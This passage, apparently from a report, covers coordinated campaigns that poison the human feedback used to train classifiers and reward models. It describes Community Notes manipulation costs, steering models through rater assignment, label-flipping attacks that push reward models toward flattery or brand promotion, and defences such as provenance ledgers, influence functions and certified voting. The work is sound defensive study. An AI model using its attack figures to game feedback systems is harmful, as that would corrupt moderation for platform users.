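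Fewer than ten ratings would have been enough to push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median quality scores over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when the researchers used only the narrower range of viewpoints that their simulated accounts had reached. So few ratings could not push any of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" over the threshold. The attack therefore worked best on notes that were already fairly close to the threshold. The researchers estimated that manipulating one note with ten ratings would cost about $30, almost all of it for phone accounts.

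These figures are for the core model alone, without X's other safeguards or any response from other people. In practice, a note that becomes visible attracts more ratings and may lose its status. The figures are also for a single note, whereas Truong and colleagues tested suppressing a whole class of notes, for which 5% of the raters would be more than 500 people. A campaign against one rare word probably falls between these two cases, because it has to affect every post containing the word, but there may be few such posts.

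*Gaming Consensus* has seven authors, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI and a fifth who was an intern there. They know the system well, but they also have an interest in showing that it is now safe. X has adopted a defense from their work that recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested, and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. This applies the principle of random assignment. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if each note drew on a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts.

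X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, checks how results change without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. This last requirement should help against a crowd of moderate raters from one side, but accounts that pretend to disagree can easily meet it.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose adding a measure of each rater's quality to X's model, which gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint. This would reduce the effect of careless accounts, but like other such measures, it is weak against a group that lies about only one target.

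### Campaigns against real notes

Indicator, a news site, found evidence of an actual operation during the 2024 election in the United Kingdom. Five accounts worked to remove corrective notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts connected with the Conservative Party. They posted notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets as unhelpful. An unusually high proportion of the corrective notes then disappeared from view.

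Nobody has established who organized the group. Its arguments were sometimes right, and some of the notes survived. The repeated wording is strong evidence of coordination. The evidence that the group caused the notes to disappear is weaker, because political notes also attract hostile ratings from many uncoordinated people. Five accounts are a negligible fraction of all raters on X, but they could be a meaningful share of those who rated a particular note.

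Organizers can also recruit real followers. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that asked them to rate a note under one of its own posts as unhelpful. The note had appeared about three hours after the post and lost its "helpful" status after about a day. The reporters found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another.

Both cases concern factual corrections, and both groups wanted to hide something others had approved. They show that people will organize to manipulate a bridging system, but there is no comparable record of anyone using one to make a harmless word look offensive.

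### Honest raters and a steered model

Quotas can fail even if every rater is honest, because they don't determine who judges which item. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two raters. Alice tends to see health advice as unsafe, and Bob tends to see political answers that way. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob a health answer, both answers may pass. If they swap, both may fail, even though each rater still judges one item honestly.

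The researchers tested this with recorded judgments. Each simulated assignment used only a few of the available ratings for each item. Someone who knew the raters' past judgments, but not their current ones, chose which rater judged which item. Each rater's workload and the number of raters per item stayed fixed, as did the demographic quotas in the DICES tests. The researchers then trained a model on the chosen ratings and tested it on new items.

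In the DICES tests, the person assigning the work tried to make the model call more conversations unsafe. The table compares the results with the average of six assignments that ignored past judgments:

| DICES test | Change in conversations marked unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 350 conversations, first split | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 350 conversations, second split | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
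| 990 conversations, smaller training set | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 990 conversations, larger training set | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first result was large, but the second, from a different split of the same dataset, was barely distinguishable from zero. In the test with the larger training set, the interval includes zero. In an earlier comparison in that test, with only two ordinary assignments, the effect was in the opposite direction, at −5.5 points. Models trained on ordinary assignments in that test also disagreed with one another on about 13% of decisions, so chance alone had a considerable effect. The experiments show that assignment can steer a model under fixed quotas, but they don't support a single estimate of how much.

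The results were steadier for a set of road videos that 48 people had rated for how hazardous each scene looked. With three raters per video, one assignment raised the model's average score by 3.6 points out of 100, and another lowered it by 3.5. The share of videos that the model marked as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points in the first case and fell by 9.5 in the second.

An employee or vendor who wanted a word blocked could send posts containing it to the raters most likely to object, and an audit of the quotas would not reveal this. This would not be staged offense, because nobody would be pretending. A similar imbalance can arise without anyone planning it when people choose what to judge, as they do when they flag content.

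A partial remedy is to fix half of the assignments in advance, using a public rule that ignores past judgments. In the road test, this cut the gap between the model steered upward and the one steered downward from 7.0 points to 2.8. With a different type of model, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5. The remedy removed about 60% of the influence and required no more ratings.

Liu and colleagues also tried having each rater judge a fixed number of items of each kind. This reduced the gap for the road videos but did not clearly improve results on the DICES conversations, probably because the groups of similar items didn't match the subjects people disagreed about. Adjusting the road model's scores afterward using a separate set of ratings also gave mixed results. One method left a clear shift in how many videos the model marked as hazardous, while the shift left by another was too uncertain to distinguish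 from zero.

The influence depended on knowing how each person reacted to particular kinds of content. When the researchers shuffled each rater's past reactions across videos, the gap nearly vanished. A developer could therefore hide rater histories from whoever assigns the work. Reputation systems need those histories, but the software that weights the votes can use them without showing them to that person.

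### When only one group feels the harm

The main objection to requiring wide agreement is that some insults hurt only the people they target. Suppose a word is a real slur against a small community, and 90% of its members but only 10% of everyone else call it offensive. Max-min agreement gives the label "offensive" a score of 10%. A model like the one Community Notes uses would attribute most of the community's objections to viewpoint. Either rule would dismiss complaints about the real slur, just as it would dismiss a hoax.

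*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) raises the same concern about choosing statements for public debates, noting that bridging methods typically have no theoretical guarantees, including for minorities. *Two Fault Lines* also finds that notes in the least-used languages on X fail because they have too few raters to form a bridge, even though the rule itself does not discriminate against them. A word known only in a small community could fail for the same reason.

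One reply is to guarantee every sizable group some representation. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tests this for lists of comments. When an algorithm favored comments that different political groups approved of, 15% of users agreed with nothing on the list. The researchers then added a rule called justified representation. For a list of ten comments, the rule requires that if at least a tenth of users all approve of the same comment, at least one of those users must approve of something on the list. The rule increased the share of users represented for all ten questions tested.

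Proportional representation works for a list, which can include something for everyone, but not for the label on a single word, because the platform must either block a post or leave it up. It is more useful one step earlier, when a developer decides which disputed words to investigate. A staged group could get its word onto that list too, but this would only lead to an investigation.

Another reply is to give the targeted group more say, as a jury can. Ten of the 16 moderators in the jury study said they had favored groups that the sample comments targeted. Giving the group more say answers the objection because people without the relevant experience would no longer outvote those who have it. But it would again let campaigners gain influence by falsely claiming to belong to the group. A developer would need some evidence of membership from before the dispute, which raises the same privacy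 problem as other identity checks.

A developer can combine the two ideas by checking whether members of the targeted community who usually disagree, such as people from different generations or political parties, agree that a word is a slur. If it is a real slur, most of them should recognize it. If a campaign from one message board invented the insult, the members who call it a slur should mostly be a small group with similar habits. No study described here has tested this, and it would require many raters. DICES had only 21 to 25 people in each of its four largest racial or ethnic groups after the quality checks. Dividing one group in half would leave about 12 people in each half, and an estimate from 12 people can easily be wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

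The objection is strongest if the developer treats a lack of agreement as proof that a word is harmless. X's Community Notes avoids the equivalent mistake by leaving a note with one-sided support as "needs more ratings" instead of marking it as unhelpful. A developer could likewise keep one-sided labels out of the training data, whether they mark the word as harmful or harmless, until someone who knows the community has examined them. A staged campaign would then fail to get the word blocked automatically, and a sincere complaint would remain open.

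That protection depends on the quality of the review. Most notes on X stay in the "needs more ratings" category permanently, and a real slur left waiting there would keep hurting people. Wide agreement is a reasonable condition for automatically blocking a word across a platform, where a mistake affects every user, but a poor one for deciding whether to protect the people who say the word is aimed at them. There, a developer should rely on reviewers from the community and the context of each post, and accept that a determined hoax may sometimes get through.

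## Provenance records and repair after an attack

When staged judgments get past a developer's defenses, the developer has to find them and undo their effect on the model. Both jobs are much easier with provenance, a record of where each judgment came from. An investigator can use this record to find the accounts behind a change in the data, but not to determine the account holders' motives.

### What to record

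| Item in the record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous rater identifier, such as a random number | Which judgments came from the same account |
| Time of the judgment | When a change began and how fast it grew |
| Channel, such as a flag, a paid task or a thumbs-down | Where the change entered the data |
| Instructions and question shown | Whether new wording could explain the change |
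| How the item was chosen | Whether the rater picked the post or the platform assigned it |
| Later edits | Who changed the judgment, and when |

Developers also need to log which judgments they used to train each version of a model. Otherwise they may find the bad labels without knowing which versions to repair.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting training data, with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not secretly change old ones. Anyone who revises a dataset, including one of human feedback, should sign the revision. If the database fails a certificate check before training, the developer should stop and audit it.

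These measures make it hard for an intruder or employee to alter labels unnoticed. They don't stop staged offense, because the false judgments arrive through the proper channel and the ledger preserves them along with the honest ones.

### Tracing a sudden rise

Suppose a platform usually collects 200 labels a week on posts containing a certain word, and 5% of them are "offensive". One week it collects 320, and 37% are "offensive". An investigator first sorts the labels by channel:

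| Channel | "Offensive" labels in a usual week | "Offensive" labels in the unusual week |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters, random posts | 7 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Paid raters, flagged posts | 2 of 30 | 5 of 50 |
| Public correction form | 1 of 20 | 105 of 120 |
| All channels | 10 of 200 | 118 of 320 |

Nearly all of the rise came through the public form. The form's instructions had not changed, so they can't explain the rise. Paid raters who judged random posts gave almost the same answers as before, so people's general view of the word had probably not changed.

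The investigator then sorts the form's labels by account. Sixty accounts supplied 96 of the 105 "offensive" labels. Of these accounts, 52 were less than ten days old, and all 60 had chosen which posts to label. Without their 96 labels, the share of "offensive" labels falls to about 10%. The rest of the rise could be due to chance or to people who saw the campaign and believed it.

The investigator now knows the week, the channel and the accounts. As with tests for collusion, finding out whether the raters were sincere still takes outside evidence, such as messages in which organizers tell people to pretend.

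The NSA suggests that slow changes in a model's data or performance probably reflect natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. This rule is unreliable for offensive language. A news report can, within a day, change how thousands of people see a symbol, and patient attackers can add a few false labels each week. Sincere racist use of the "OK" sign grew over about two years, but a hoax helped start it.

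### How far official guidance helps

Much of the 2025 guidance concerns data that developers collect from the web. For example, it warns that attackers can edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot captures the false text before anyone corrects it. It cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests randomizing the order in which pages are copied and freezing edits long enough for review. A developer could similarly hold new labels before training on them, which would give investigators time to notice a burst of labels.

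Other parts of the guidance fit staged offense less well. The NSA recommends trusting web data that many sites agree on, but the purpose of a staged campaign is to fake agreement. The agency also recommends removing statistically unusual data, which could remove a sincere minority's judgments. Its advice not to store suspicious data makes sense for a corrupted file, but an investigator needs the suspicious labels as evidence, and some may turn out to be honest.

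The NSA published further guidance in March 2026, covering the whole AI supply chain, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that, under the guidance, organizations should quarantine and test outside data before moving it into internal systems. Judgments from a public form seem to deserve the same treatment.

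NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing a more detailed series of security controls for AI systems. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) describes the planned volumes, including ones for developers and for people who adapt generative models. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

### Estimating which judgments changed the model

Sometimes a developer notices strange behavior first and has to work backward to the data. An influence estimate predicts how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this idea to reward models. They measure the effect of each preference comparison on the model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons:

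influence = −(gradient of trusted-set error)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the comparison's error)

A gradient lists how the error would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the training error curves, which affects how far one comparison can move the model. A positive result means giving the comparison more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

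The exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so the researchers approximate H⁻¹ and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds.

To test the method, Min and colleagues reversed some of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons. They reversed 6.56% in one experiment to favor long answers, and 4.17% in another to favor flattering ones. The method ranked a randomly chosen reversed comparison as more suspicious than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing.

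Those results are useful but far from precise. If the suspicion scores in the length experiment followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the 984 reversed comparisons would also flag about 5,100 of the other 14,016.

When the researchers applied the method to the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged another 38 of the suspicious labels to be correct and the remaining 15 to be ties. The ranking is therefore a good way to decide which labels to review first, but automatically deleting the most suspicious ones would also remove many correct labels.

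The trusted set can be small, since about 50 comparisons were enough in these tests, but it has to resemble the training data. When the researchers used a trusted set from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. To investigate a disputed word, a developer would need trusted comparisons involving that word, and whoever judged them would determine what counted as an error. If the judges all found the word harmless, the method could flag a sincere minority's comparisons along with the staged ones.

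### Looking inside the reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead look for the patterns a reward model has learned. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes another model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features and uses 64 at a time.

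The researchers first find the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset. GPT-4o then rates each feature's relevance to safety, and the researchers keep the 32 with the top rating. One of these responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Each comparison scores higher the more strongly the preferred answer activates the safe features, and the less strongly it activates the unsafe ones, relative to the rejected answer. A low score suggests that the rater may have chosen the less safe answer.

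They tested the scores by removing the lowest-scoring comparisons from a dataset of about 102,000 and training new reward models on the rest. The table shows results on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test:

| Comparisons removed | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| 4%, chosen at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| 4%, with the lowest scores | 94.20 | 96.46 |
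| 10%, with the lowest scores | 93.42 | 95.76 |

Removing 4% helped more than removing 10%, and the researchers suggest that heavier filtering discards rare but informative examples. In the opposite test, they reversed the 0.5% of comparisons with the highest scores. The smaller model's safety score fell to 83.11, while its score for ordinary chat barely changed. Both tests show that the features identify comparisons that matter for safety.

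They don't show how many of the removed comparisons were wrong, so they give no error rate for finding false labels. Human annotators checked GPT-4o's ratings on 500 randomly chosen features. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

After a campaign, a developer could use SAFER to check whether an innocent use of the disputed word activates the feature for discriminatory content. No one has tested SAFER this way, and it might miss a single word. It reads the model's activity at the end of each sentence because safety usually depends on more than one word. A rare word also may not have its own feature.

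### Training on separate groups of raters

A developer can also limit the damage before finding any false judgments. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. Changing one label can affect only one vote. But a single rater's labels may be in many parts, so to protect against raters, the developer has to keep each person's labels in one part.

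*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. One version assigns each user to a group using a fixed mathematical function of the user's ID. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote.

Suppose a developer divides raters into 101 groups and trains one classifier on each. Eighty classifiers call a word harmless and 21 call it offensive. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can reverse the vote of one classifier. If 29 raters each reverse a different one, the result is 51 to 50, and the word still counts as harmless. Thirty raters could reverse the result. In general, with two labels and an odd number of classifiers, the number of raters that the result can withstand is

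(winning votes − losing votes) ÷ 2, rounded down

The formula also helps after a suspected attack. If the classifiers call a word offensive by 60 votes to 41, as few as ten dishonest raters could have decided the result, so the developer should investigate. If the vote is 100 to 1, an attacker would have needed at least 50.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Each rater belongs to one group and can't choose or change it.
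- Training is deterministic, so the same labels always produce the same classifier.
- Nothing a rater does affects the other groups' data. Flags that determine what everyone else judges would break this condition, as would a reputation score calculated across all groups.

It also counts accounts, not people. An attacker who couldn't choose the groups would need about 48 Sybil accounts, on average, to reach 30 of the 80 classifiers that voted "harmless". At $5 each, the accounts would cost $240. Honest raters in the same group may outweigh one false label, so reaching a classifier doesn't guarantee changing its vote, but the developer can no longer be certain of the result.

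The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from much less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Levine and Feizi report that accuracy fell from 70% with 50 parts to 45% with 1,000. On simpler images of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 93% with 3,000 parts.

Accuracy suffers much less if attackers can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn general patterns from all the images and use only its own part's labels. With this method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91% with 50 parts and 89% with 1,000. With 1,000 parts, half of the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly even if an attacker changed 392 labels. This is encouraging for defense against staged offense, because the posts are usually genuine and only the labels are false.

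In a test of FLCert with 1,000 simulated users and 500 groups, Cao and colleagues guaranteed 81% accuracy on handwritten digits no matter what 100 malicious users did.

Rare words are harder to handle. A word with 40 training examples can appear in at most 40 of the 101 groups, so at least 61 classifiers would have to judge it from the rest of the sentence. This helps against a hoax, because 60 campaigners would reach only about 45 groups on average, too few for a majority, but it would hinder 60 sincere people reporting a real slur just as much.

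In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models by having several models vote on each token (a word or part of a word). They manipulated 10% of a preference dataset to promote targets such as Tesla and Starbucks, then compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models trained on separate parts. Voting lowered the attack's success rate in every test, including from 48.9% to 5.7% in the test where the attack had worked best.

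The formal guarantee was much weaker than that result. With 20 models, it can cover at most nine changed comparisons, far fewer than 60 staged votes. If an attacker changed nine, ordinary voting could guarantee the first token of only 10% to 46% of answers, depending on the model. The limit is also measured in training examples, so a developer would need to group the data by rater to measure it in accounts.

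Voting is also slow. In another experiment, 500 small models took 150 seconds to respond on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel on many processors would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation.

### Repairing the model

The first step is to quarantine the suspicious judgments, which means keeping them out of training without deleting them. In the earlier example, the developer would quarantine the 96 labels and stop training on new labels for that word from the public form. It should also examine the 60 accounts' other labels, since the group may have targeted more than one word.

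Next, the developer has new raters judge the same posts. It should assign them at random, show them the surrounding conversation and hide the earlier labels. Some raters should belong to any community the word supposedly insults. Nine raters per post would mean 864 judgments for the 96 posts. If these raters also call the word offensive, the complaint may have been sincere, or the campaign may have persuaded other people.

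The developer can then roll back to a version of the model from before the attack or retrain it without the quarantined labels. Rolling back is quick, but the model loses everything useful it has learned since, including any real new slurs. Retraining takes longer but keeps the genuine labels. A platform could do both, using the old version until the new one is ready.

Further training on clean data may not be enough to repair the damaged model. Fendley and colleagues use the term "persistence" for how well poisoning survives further training and other defenses, and some of the refusals that Al Mamun and colleagues induced persisted in this way. Restarting from a version that was never trained on the staged judgments is safer. For an assistant, that means retraining the reward model and then the assistant itself, because correcting the reward model doesn't change an assistant that has already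 learned from it.

Finally, the developer tests the repaired model on ordinary uses of the word. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen harmless posts, its true error rate on such posts is probably below 1%. The test should also include real insults, because a classifier that ignores the word would pass a test of only harmless posts. A platform should then restore the posts it wrongly removed and cancel any resulting strikes.

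### Keeping old and new meanings apart

Rolling back is the wrong repair when the meaning of a word or symbol really has changed. Dated labels let a developer keep evidence of both meanings. Each label needs the date of the post as well as the date of the judgment, because a rater in 2020 might read a later meaning into a 2015 photograph of an "OK" sign. The developer can then judge each post by what the symbol meant at the time of posting.

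A simple way to use the dates is to give recent labels more weight. Suppose a developer has 950 harmless examples of a word from four years ago, and the weight of a label halves every year. The old examples now count as about 59. The table shows the share of "offensive" labels after either a real change in meaning or a staged campaign:

| New labels | Equal weights | Weight halves every year |
|---|---|---|
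| 100 honest labels, 30 of them "offensive" | 3% | 19% |
| 60 staged labels, all "offensive" | 6% | 50% |

Giving recent labels extra weight helps the classifier notice a real change in a word's meaning, but it also makes a staged campaign far more powerful. One safeguard is to withhold the extra weight until the new meaning has lasted several months and appears in random posts judged by assigned raters. Most quick hoaxes would fail this test. In the meantime, human reviewers would have to handle complaints about the word, or people targeted by a real new slur would go unprotected.

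### Traceability and the safety of raters

Records that help an investigator find false raters can also endanger honest ones. A long list of someone's judgments may reveal their religion, politics or sexuality, even without a name, and the timestamps may show when they work or sleep. If the records leaked, a hate group could try to identify the people who had labeled its posts. Raters who fear this may stop reporting abuse.

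The investigator in the earlier example needed to know which labels came from the same account, when the account was opened and how it was used, but didn't need anyone's name. A developer can therefore store names and email addresses separately, let very few people link them to the pseudonymous identifiers, and delete the link after a fixed period. Deleting it sooner protects raters better but makes it harder to recognize someone who returns with new accounts.

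An append-only ledger makes deletion harder. The NSA accepts that developers may need to remove old material from such databases. Keeping personal details outside the ledger would avoid part of the conflict, because a developer could delete them without rewriting the label history.

NSA also recommends privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, and federated learning, which keeps data with its owners. Noise can make a model less accurate, though, and an investigator can't inspect labels that never leave users' devices. FLCert, which was designed for federated learning, can limit the influence of a small number of dishonest users without anyone seeing their labels, but it can't show the developer whose labels to remove.

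For most platforms, the better compromise is to keep detailed pseudonymous records for a limited time and restrict who can search them. Without records, a developer that discovers a campaign may have to discard a whole channel, including honest users' judgments.
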